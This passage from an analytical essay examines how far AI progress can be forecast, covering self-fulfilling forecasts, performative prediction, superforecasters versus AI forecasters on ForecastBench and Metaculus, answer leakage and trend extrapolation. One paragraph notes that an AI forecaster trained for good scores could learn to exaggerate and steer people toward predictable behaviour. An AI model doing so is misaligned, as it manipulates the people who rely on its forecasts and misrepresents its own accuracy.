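Yampolskiy limits the conclusion to precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, and accepts that forecasts can still be better than random guesses. Chess shows how much this leaves open. Under the standard Elo rating system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.91, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. With a lead of 800 points, the expected score is 0.99. A spectator who couldn't guess a single move can therefore be almost sure of the result. Yampolskiy makes the same point about IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. Its developers did not know which moves it would make but expected it to try to win.

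Alpöge describes something similar in his account of the Riemann proof, which Mowshowitz quotes. He chose the general approach but could not predict the steps Claude then suggested, which left him "in awe".

Chess is an unusually easy case, though, because the rules are fixed, the players' goal is known and past games show how strong they are. A spectator who didn't know whether the stronger player wanted to win or lose could expect a decisive result but couldn't predict the winner. A player's greater ability makes the outcome easier to predict only if the forecaster knows that player's goal.

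In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that people could forecast much of what a superintelligence would do from the values of its creators. This requires knowing which values they will hold and whether the system will share them. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, makes the more modest suggestion that forecasters can exclude whatever the laws of physics forbid, though this leaves an enormous number of possible futures.

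### Detail, dates and probabilities

Popper's argument and Vinge's principle limit forecasts of detail, such as the content of a new theory or the exact moves of a smarter agent, but not forecasts of dates. The limit on rule 110 does affect dates, because no general method can determine whether or when a pattern will appear.

A forecaster can still give a probability in such a case. If 30% of randomly chosen starting rows have produced a certain pattern within a million steps, 30% is a reasonable forecast for the next randomly chosen row. An argument could set a ceiling on the accuracy of probabilities only by showing how much outcomes vary among cases that look the same to the forecaster. Of these arguments, only Wolpert's does anything like this, and only for predictors trying to outguess each other.

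The base rates for the Riemann hypothesis worked the same way as the 30% for rule 110, but they came from decades of work by human mathematicians. By 2026 AI systems were doing much of the work, so the next case did not resemble the earlier ones.

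## What happens when a forecast changes what it forecasts?

Wolpert's two devices cannot both be right, because one of them reacts to the other's answer. A published forecast can have a similar problem if the people it concerns read it and change what they do. A forecast is self-affecting if publishing it changes the chance of what it forecasts. Forecasts of AI may be self-affecting, since investors, developers and governments read them.

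### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

The best-known example is an imaginary bank described by the sociologist Robert Merton in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The bank is financially sound until its depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money, which makes it fail. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, don't affect its orbit. A footnote mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. For instance, if a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers may switch to it and make it busy.

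Self-fulfilling forecasts make track records misleading. Anyone who forecast the bank's failure would get an excellent Brier score, even though the bank would have survived without the rumour. To show that a belief was self-fulfilling, we need to know what happens without it. Merton found such a test in American trade unions, whose white members often justified excluding Black workers by calling them strikebreakers. Strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where unions began to admit them, so Merton concluded that the exclusion had caused it.

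The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem makes economic forecasting impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction* that he believed any authoritative public forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes fleeing by train from his enemy Moriarty. Holmes can get off at Dover or earlier, at Canterbury. If a newspaper announced that he would choose Dover, Moriarty would go there, so Holmes would choose Canterbury. But Moriarty might expect that switch, and the reasoning would continue without end.

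A forecast of probabilities can avoid this regress. If the two stations are otherwise equally good for both men, announcing a 50% chance that Holmes will choose each gives neither man a reason to prefer one. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster (2008) proved a related result for repeated games. If the players base their choices on public forecasts from a suitably calibrated method, their average behaviour approaches a mixture of Nash equilibria, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

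### A forecast that stays true after publication

In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a public forecast can change events and still come true. Write R(p) for the true chance of an event after a forecaster publishes the probability p. The published forecast is right if

p = R(p)

Their theorem says that at least one such forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true chance jump. The proof uses only the gap R(p) − p, which can't be negative when p is 0, because no chance is below 0, and can't be positive when p is 1, because no chance is above 1. Since R is continuous, the gap changes without jumping, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1.

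Suppose a serious accident has an 80% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast. People take more precautions when the published probability p is higher, so the true chance becomes R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. Publishing 80% would reduce the true chance to 32%, making the forecast badly wrong. Publishing 50% would be accurate, because p = 0.5 solves p = 0.8 − 0.6p.

Now suppose a government acts only if the published forecast is above 50%, and its action cuts the chance from 80% to 20%. A forecast of 50% or less is too low, because the government doesn't act and the chance stays at 80%, while a forecast above 50% is too high, because the government acts and the chance falls to 20%. No published forecast can be right, and the theorem doesn't apply because the government's response jumps at 50%.

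A forecaster who doesn't know R could try to learn it from similar cases by publishing a forecast, seeing how often the event happens, and publishing that frequency next time. The table shows the results when the first forecast is 80%. The last row is for a bank that is very unlikely to fail unless the published chance of failure exceeds 30%, in which case its depositors panic.

| True chance after publication | Forecasts that come true | Successive corrections from 80% |
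|---|---|---|
| 0.8 − 0.6p | 50% | 32%, 61%, 44%, 54%, settling at 50% |
| 80% if p is at most 50%, otherwise 20% | None | 20%, 80%, 20%, 80% and so on |
| Falls steadily from 80% to 20% as p rises from 40% to 60% | 50% | 20%, 80%, 20%, 80% and so on |
| 2% if p is at most 30%, otherwise 95% | 2% and 95% | 95% every time |

In the third row, a correct forecast exists, but the corrections keep overshooting it. In the last row, two correct forecasts exist, and the bank's survival depends on which one the forecaster publishes.

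Even if a correct forecast exists, finding it may require information that nobody has. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how far the public will believe the forecast. If only half the audience in the first example responds, R(p) becomes 0.8 − 0.3p and the correct forecast rises to about 62%. A forecaster who expected everyone to respond would publish 50%, but the true chance would then be 65%.

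Palacio-Vera's own model has two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe the forecast. When everyone is a tracker, a correct public forecast depends on the forecaster's credibility. AI companies could behave either way. One might avoid a product because it expects many rivals to build it, while another might speed up its research because it expects its rivals to speed up theirs.

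The theorem also covers a simpler situation than most real economies. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Stable forecasts and good forecasts

Machine-learning researchers have extended this work from single forecasts to models that make many forecasts about individuals. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default and charges the riskier ones more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Forecasts that influence their outcomes are called "performative".

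Let D(θ) be the data that result when the bank uses a model with settings θ. The settings θ* are performatively stable if

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

Here Z is one borrower's record, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and "argmin" means the settings with the lowest average penalty. So a model is stable if no other model would have done better on the data its own use produced. The bank could retrain it on that data and get the same model.

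Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

The sensitivity ε measures how much the data change when the model changes. β measures how much the penalty's slope changes when the data change, and γ is the penalty's minimum curvature around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the accident example with squared error, this ratio is 0.6, so ten rounds remove more than 99% of the initial error. In the steep part of the third row of the table, the ratio is 3, and the corrections do not settle.

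A stable forecast is not necessarily a good one. Suppose firms adopt a new technical standard mainly if they expect others to, and a published forecast of p gives the standard a chance of success of R(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The only stable forecast is 50%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Announcing 100% raises the true chance to 90% and announcing 0% lowers it to 10%, and either forecast has an expected score of 0.1. Retraining would lead to the stable forecast, even though every other forecast scores better. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar case in which methods for finding stable models arrive at the worst available model.

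The Brier score is guaranteed to reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Here it does, and the forecaster gets the best score by exaggerating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish "learning", or predicting existing conditions better, from "steering", or pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. An AI forecaster trained to get good scores could learn to steer too. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* analyses a training method that ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome and so leads to forecasts that come true once published. This removes the reward for exaggerating, but a forecast that the bank will fail could still be self-fulfilling.

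### What randomising can achieve

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who can randomise can always get as close as they like to a broad form of calibration, even when people respond abruptly to forecasts. In the government example, the forecaster could publish 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half. The event would then happen in 80% of the cases where the forecast was 50% and 20% of the cases where it was 50.1%. Overall, it would happen 50% of the time, which closely matches the forecasts.

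This solution has two weaknesses. Anyone who noticed the extra 0.1% could make a much better forecast than the published one. Perdomo also showed that such forecasts can account for none of the variation in outcomes, like a forecast of a 30% chance of rain every day. The stable 50% forecast for the technical standard accounts for none of it.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved a broader result. A forecaster can keep all the models that a standard learning method produces over time and choose one at random for each use. This mixture approaches stability as the number of models grows, even if the response to the forecasts has sudden jumps. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence of such a jump in Wisconsin public schools, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. Students' actual chance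 of graduating jumps at that cut-off.

Finding one stable model without randomising can be much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once the response is even slightly stronger than Perdomo and colleagues' condition allows, the problem can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which computer scientists don't expect any fast method to solve. This difficulty arises when a model has many settings. If the forecast is a single probability and the response to it is continuous, a forecaster who could test any number would quickly find a correct one by repeatedly halving the range.

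*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) surveys methods that choose each forecast to correct past errors, without trying to explain what causes the outcomes. These methods all need many rounds of feedback. A school system can use them because it makes predictions about thousands of students every year. But the first AI system to automate AI research will arrive only once, so nobody can publish a hundred forecasts of its arrival and measure the response to each.

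### Have forecasts changed AI?

Computer chips are the strongest example of a technology forecast becoming a plan. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. From the 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps listing what each part of the industry had to achieve to stay on the trend. The forecast clearly influenced their plans, but we can't tell how much faster chips improved as a result, because there was no chip industry without the forecast to compare with.

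Scaling laws, fitted formulas that link a model's training resources to its measured error, may influence investment in a similar way. Publishing such a formula can give companies a reason to buy more computing power, though it doesn't change what a given amount achieves. AI could then reach a forecast ability earlier than it otherwise would. This is plausible, but companies also invest because customers want their products and rivals are spending heavily. Nobody has separated these causes well enough to say how much investment the formulas produced.

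Developers can also train an AI system specifically for a well-known benchmark, or standard test. Its score may then rise much more than its general ability, so a correct forecast of the score could give a false impression of progress. The test's prominence may be enough to make developers train for it, even without a forecast.

There is evidence of who has read AI scenarios, but not of what the scenarios changed. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes how AI might develop over the following years and has two endings, a race and a slowdown. They wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy, but they also hoped to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". Rodriguez and Cox reported in 2026 that millions of people had read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, also spoke to a Senate subcommittee in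 September 2026 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

Campaigners have also used forecasts for 2027. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* paired them with policy proposals, including national security audits of the most advanced AI systems. This shows that campaigners tried to influence policy, but showing that a forecast did so would take more evidence, such as officials changing their plans after reading it.

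Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A warning about a dangerous race could persuade governments to slow it down, making the forecast wrong. It could also persuade each country that its rival will not slow down. Merton described how a belief that war is inevitable can lead two nations to arm against each other, making war more likely. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* reports the view that *AI 2027* and another scenario, *Situational Awareness*, are helping to create the race they describe. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the companies were already competing before *AI 2027* appeared, so the race itself is not evidence for it.

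### Private and conditional forecasts

One remedy is to keep forecasts private, but this works only if nobody who receives the forecast acts on it in a way that affects the outcome. A secret forecast for the government in the example would have the same problem as a public one. A private forecast that nobody uses avoids all feedback but has little value. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes or checking the forecaster's record, and it may give insiders an unfair advantage.

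Another remedy is to publish conditional forecasts, which resemble Lorenz's what-if estimates. The forecaster in the government example could say that the chance is 80% if the government does not act and 20% if it does. Both statements can be true, whatever the government decides. The conditional forecast that applies has an expected Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. A single published probability has an expected score of at least 0.25, because the government's response always puts the true chance on the other side of 50%.

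The drawback is that half of the forecast remains untested. If the government acts, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Comparing many cases may not solve this, because governments tend to act when they have reason to worry. Suppose government action reduces the chance of an accident from 90% to 60% in dangerous cases, and from 20% to 10% in mild ones. If the government can tell them apart and acts only in the dangerous cases, accidents will follow 60% of the time when it acts and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Action will seem to triple the risk, although it reduces the risk in both kinds of case.

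The number of possible conditional forecasts also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten policies that a government might or might not adopt have 1,024 possible combinations, so forecasters have to choose a few important ones.

Forecasts that affect their own outcomes therefore face a hard ceiling only when they take certain forms. In the government example, no single published probability could be correct, however much data the forecaster had, but a forecaster who understood the response could still give the government everything it needed to decide. For AI, the more common obstacle is that forecasters don't know how people will respond, and that uncertainty is at least partly epistemic.

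*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a conditional forecast than the same team's previous scenario, *AI 2027*. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 because the US and Chinese governments take decisive action, and would have arrived in 2030 if they hadn't. The team calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. If the governments followed it and 2030 passed without superintelligence, that would not show that the 2030 date was wrong, because that date assumed they would not act.

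## How far ahead can the best forecasters see, and can AI systems see further?

Publishing a forecast usually has little effect on who wins a foreign election or whether a border moves, so researchers can collect predictions of such events and score them against the outcomes. Forecasting tournaments do this with many people and many questions. Researchers have used them to identify some unusually accurate forecasters and, in recent years, to compare those forecasters with AI systems.

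### From experts to superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about where the Cold War was heading. He began collecting checkable predictions from a growing range of experts and waiting to see who was right (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

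Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, say the book did not show that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, although many people remember it that way. Specialists working in their own field did struggle to beat experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat a simple rule that assumes things will keep happening as often as before. If a country has changed its leader in 20% of past years, the rule gives a 20% chance for next year.

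IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored the next large test, a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a research team that included Tetlock, answered hundreds of questions. One question, opened in September 2011, was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of that year.

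The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a tutorial that advised them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence. They assigned others to teams that debated their forecasts online. At the end of each year, they picked the most accurate 2%, called them "superforecasters" and let them work together the following year. All three measures improved accuracy.

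The project also combined individual forecasts. It gave the best forecasters extra weight and then moved the combined forecast further from 50%, according to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a 2015 talk by Tetlock. The project took the second step because forecasters may have different evidence. If three forecasters start from even odds and each has a separate clue that doubles the odds of an event, each will say 67%, but someone with all three clues would put the odds at 8 to 1, or 89%. If they all had the same clue, 67% would be right.

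### How much of the improvement was noise?

A forecaster can improve by learning more about the world or by making better use of what they already know. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that separates the two. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how much of the relevant evidence a forecaster uses. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, for example from reacting to an irrelevant news story.

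They illustrate the model with an example in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters state the probability of two heads. Some forecasters see the first toss. Others see the first toss and an unrelated toss, which they mistake for the second. The table extends the example to a group of such forecasters, each misled by a different unrelated toss.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
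|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing | 25% | 0.19 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss and an unrelated one | 0% or 100% | 0.25 |
| Average of many people misled in this way | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Sees both tosses | 0% or 100% | 0 |

Averaging forecasts halves the misled forecasters' score, although nobody has learned anything about the second toss. It can't take the score below 0.125, because that is the best score that people who have seen only the first toss can expect.

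For real questions, the model assumes that an event happens if the sum of all the relevant evidence, Z*, is above zero. The forecaster acts on an imperfect impression of that sum, Z. If Z* has a variance of 1, then

bias = E[Z] − E[Z*]

information = Cov(Z, Z*)

noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

Here Cov, the covariance, measures how closely the impression follows the evidence. Information runs from 0 to 1, while noise has no upper limit.

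To check their method, Satopää and colleagues chose values that resembled the tournament's untrained forecasters, with a bias of 0.5 towards expecting change, information of 0.2 and noise of 1. Change occurred in 21% of cases. With these values, the model gives an expected Brier score of about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.17 from forecasting a 21% chance of change every time. Removing the noise would improve the score to 0.18, and removing the bias as well would bring it to 0.15. Any further improvement would require more information.

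When they applied the model to tournament forecasts made 30 days before each question closed, noise reduction was the largest part of the gain from training, from teamwork and from selecting superforecasters. This was a surprise, because the training was meant to reduce bias. The website Commoncog quotes Satopää's rule of thumb that noise reduction accounted for about half of the project's improvement in accuracy.

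So about half of the improvement brought forecasters closer to the ceiling for the information they already had, without raising it. This kind of improvement must end once noise reaches zero. After that, an unbiased forecaster can improve only by finding more information.

The model doesn't measure how much more information forecasters could have found. Its maximum of 1 means knowing all the relevant evidence, including evidence that doesn't exist yet. Satopää and colleagues class evidence not yet available as aleatory, or due to chance. But some future events follow from present facts that a better-informed forecaster could have known, so the share of error classed as aleatory is not a hard ceiling.

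### What happens at longer horizons

Satopää and colleagues used only questions that were open for 180 days or less, so their results provide little evidence about forecasts for the next decade. *Expert Political Judgment* mainly covered forecasts one to five years ahead, and accuracy fell as the horizon grew, at a rate that depended on region and subject.

The main evidence on longer horizons comes from a small side project to that book. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people and also asked which national borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

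Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 on nuclear weapons, against 0.057 for non-specialists (lower is better). Specialists had no advantage on borders, where they scored 0.097 against 0.092. Scores worsened with each extra year of horizon, by about 0.002 for nuclear weapons and 0.005 for borders.

Those rates are a poor measure of lost skill, because the scores would have worsened anyway. Only 1 of the 42 events in the nuclear questions had happened after 5 years, but 5 had after 25. Someone who knew these totals but couldn't tell one country from another would have scored 0.02 at 5 years and 0.10 at 25.

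A better measure is how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing would give 50%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports 97% for specialists and 89% for other forecasters on 25-year nuclear forecasts. For border forecasts, the figure was 86% at 5 years and at least 75% at every horizon.

This is real skill at a horizon where many scholars expected none, but the evidence comes from very few events. All five positive nuclear cases came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, with Pakistan and North Korea each counted twice, once for each survey. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and have known warning signs, and the follow-up describes most of the questions as easy compared with those in other tournaments. Participants answered in a hurry on a scale with steps of 10%, and 65%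 of their answers were zero.

The specialists' measured advantage also depends on how history happened to turn out. It grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons by 2022, which they considered moderately plausible, and disappeared when they assumed that a nuclear war had taken place.

Some errors in long-range forecasts are arithmetic mistakes. A steady risk of 1% a year compounds to 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). People who average the yearly risks will say 1%, and people who add them will say 100%. Training could remove these mistakes, so they are not evidence of a ceiling.

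Scoring old predictions lets researchers study long-range forecasting without waiting 25 years for new results, but it is difficult. Luke Muehlhauser explained why in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1975 said that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000, without saying whether an occasional burst would count. Others are precise but can't be checked, because nobody kept measuring the quantity or the records are secret. These problems leave forecasters with little evidence of how well long-range forecasting works, though they don't show that it is impossible.

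There is a little more evidence for intermediate horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate over roughly three years.

The 25-year results are therefore encouraging for forecasts of slow changes with visible causes. AI capabilities have changed quickly, so forecasters may not predict them as well.

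### AI systems catch up

Early language models were poor forecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Schoenegger and Park in which OpenAI's GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering 50% to every question. A year later, the combined forecasts of twelve models were about as accurate as those of a crowd of 925 people.

The main comparison of AI systems with superforecasters is ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. A computer generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

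The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better. The first row comes from *Foresight Arena* and the second from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The third is converted from figures that Harford gives on a different scale. Scores can be compared only within a row, because the questions and the method of adjusting for their difficulty have changed.

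| Results from | Best AI system | Superforecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.122 | 0.096 | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.020 |
| Autumn 2026 | 0.097 | 0.097 | Less than 0.001 |

In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. Language models without such additions were still behind. In the autumn, Harford put their score at just over 61 on the institute's scale, where 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 50. The public scored 62.8, the best specialised system 68.8 and superforecasters 68.9.

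All the superforecasters' predictions in this comparison date from July 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that these forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. This is a reasonable objection, since teamwork was one of the measures that improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

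Metaculus runs a more recent comparison. It gives the same questions to AI bots and to ten professional forecasters, or Pros, and hides the Pros' answers from the bots. It then compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. The questions resolve within months. One from spring 2026 was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the earlier margins of error come from *AI forecasting in 2026*. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

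| Tournament | Bots' score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes 0 (p = 0.94) |

The score uses the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave that outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less.

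The best individual human forecasters have kept a small lead over bots. Metaculus found that nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The spring comparison used about a hundred questions, so luck could easily change the order of forecasters this close. Combining more bots did not help. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, probably because weak bots share many of the same errors.

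AI systems have a slight advantage in other tournaments. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup that August, including first. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concluded that AI equals or beats the best people on standard forecasting questions. That conclusion fits the evidence for short-range questions.

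### Borrowed answers

An AI system can score well without being a good forecaster if it has access to the answers. The quickest way to test one is to ask about past events, but its training data may describe what happened, and a web search may return articles written afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this problem, called leakage, as a reason to doubt several claims that AI has beaten superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that fixed sets of questions also become less useful over time, because each new model trains on more recent data.

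*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that avoids leakage by using only questions that are still open when forecasts are submitted. Researchers have to wait for the results, so long-range questions are slow to score.

Participants can also gain accuracy by copying market prices. For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives most participants the price from ten days before the forecast is due. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar implies a chance of about 36%. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

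Dominus (2026, *The Copier Line*) calculated how much the prices help. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 on the 100-point scale without the prices, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with them. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to the price made their forecasts worse on average. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of entries tested.

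The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored about 75.6 and Cassi's system about 76.6. Without the correction, both beat the price by a statistically significant margin. Dominus defends leaving out the correction for these two because other people had already singled them out. That is a good argument for the superforecasters, who earned their title in earlier tournaments, but a weaker one for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because of its high score on this same test.

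*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) similarly found that general-purpose models added almost no information to the market price over two years, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round available. A general-purpose model's score could therefore improve because the model adds less noise to the price, even if it adds no more information.

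Good Judgment reports that when the Financial Times compared forecasts of US interest rates, an AI system again relied heavily on market prices and only matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters in the comparison gave a 100% chance of a cut, while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but moving from 92% to 100% on one question improves the Brier score for that question by only 0.006. It would take many such decisions to show that the superforecasters knew something the market didn't.

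### Would a plateau reveal a ceiling?

Harford points out that a score of 68.9 is much better than guessing but far from perfect. A forecaster would get that score by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't. The score does not by itself show that people and machines have both reached the limit of what anyone can foresee.

The bots' gain between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from luck, but two tournaments are too few to show that AI has stopped improving. The institute says superforecasters are only a reference point and that AI may pass them. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, notes that AI systems still fail to read some web pages, make mistakes with probability and are sometimes overconfident. Fixing those faults would probably raise their scores.

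If the scores level off, the choice of questions may be the cause. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. If an event has a 3% chance of happening, a forecast of 3% has an expected Brier score of 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029, so even someone who knew the outcome would improve on it by only 0.029 on average. Other questions are about things like chess players' ratings, and a limit on predicting those would not apply to wars or new technologies.

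People and AI systems could also stop improving at the same level of accuracy because they use the same news and prices. As with the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge, this would suggest a practical ceiling on forecasting from that information, not a hard one.

In Dominus's figures for 3,175 questions, market prices had a Brier score of 0.0843 ten days before the due date and 0.0767 on the due date. Ten days of news removed 9% of the error. The prices don't show how much of that news reported things that were already settled but not yet public.

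Researchers can get round this problem by using a world they can run more than once. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game and play it forward many times to find the true probability of each outcome from that position. They can then calculate the best score anyone could get and see how far short a forecaster falls, though this ceiling would apply only to the game.

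None of these tests yet shows whether AI can forecast further ahead than people. Its successes are on questions that resolve within days or months, and leakage prevents researchers from asking today's models to forecast the past 25 years. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1997 and give it Tetlock's questions about nuclear weapons and borders. Otherwise, they will have to ask new questions and wait for the outcomes.

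## Which parts of AI progress follow a trend?

Tournaments can't yet show how well anyone forecasts AI ten years ahead, but forecasters can also extend trends that already have a long record. They do this with the computing power AI companies use, the test scores of AI systems and the length of the tasks those systems can complete. Some of these trends have been much steadier than others.

### What past technologies show

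Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this method on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. They modeled each cost as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if one raises the cost, the next year's change starts from that higher level.

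The forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it t years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is then about

K²(t + t²/m)

K is the typical size of a year's shock, so a K of 0.15 means that a year's change in cost usually differs from the average change by about 15%. The first term, t, accounts for the new shock added each year. The second term accounts for error in the estimated drift, which is typically K/√m when the estimate uses m yearly changes. A forecast t years ahead repeats that error t times.

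The table shows this calculation for m = 6, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates of K for solar panels (0.15) and DNA sequencing (0.83). The last two columns give the typical error as a factor. The true cost should be within that factor of the forecast about two-thirds of the time.

| Years ahead | From new shocks (t) | From the wrong drift (t²/6) | Total | Solar panels | DNA sequencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
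| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.17 | 9.17 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 16.67 | 26.67 | 2.2 | 73 |

The two sources of error are equal when t = m, which is six years in this case. Beyond that, most of the error comes from not knowing the underlying rate. This error is epistemic, and a longer record would reduce it. The error from new shocks would remain even if the forecaster knew the rate exactly. But it is a ceiling only for someone relying on the cost record alone, since someone who knew which factories were about to open might foresee some of the shocks.

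K also has to be estimated from the same few years, so the full formula multiplies the total by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 5/3 when m = 6.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by going back to each past year in their data and forecasting later costs from the five most recent changes, which gave 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because shocks come in runs, so one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond added a number to the formula to account for this. They chose its value to match the errors, so the better fit is partly a result of that choice, but this one number was enough to match the errors at almost all 20 horizons.

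Their selection of technologies may make trends look more reliable than they are. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so rapid progress in AI may make it harder to forecast.

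### Computing power and training loss

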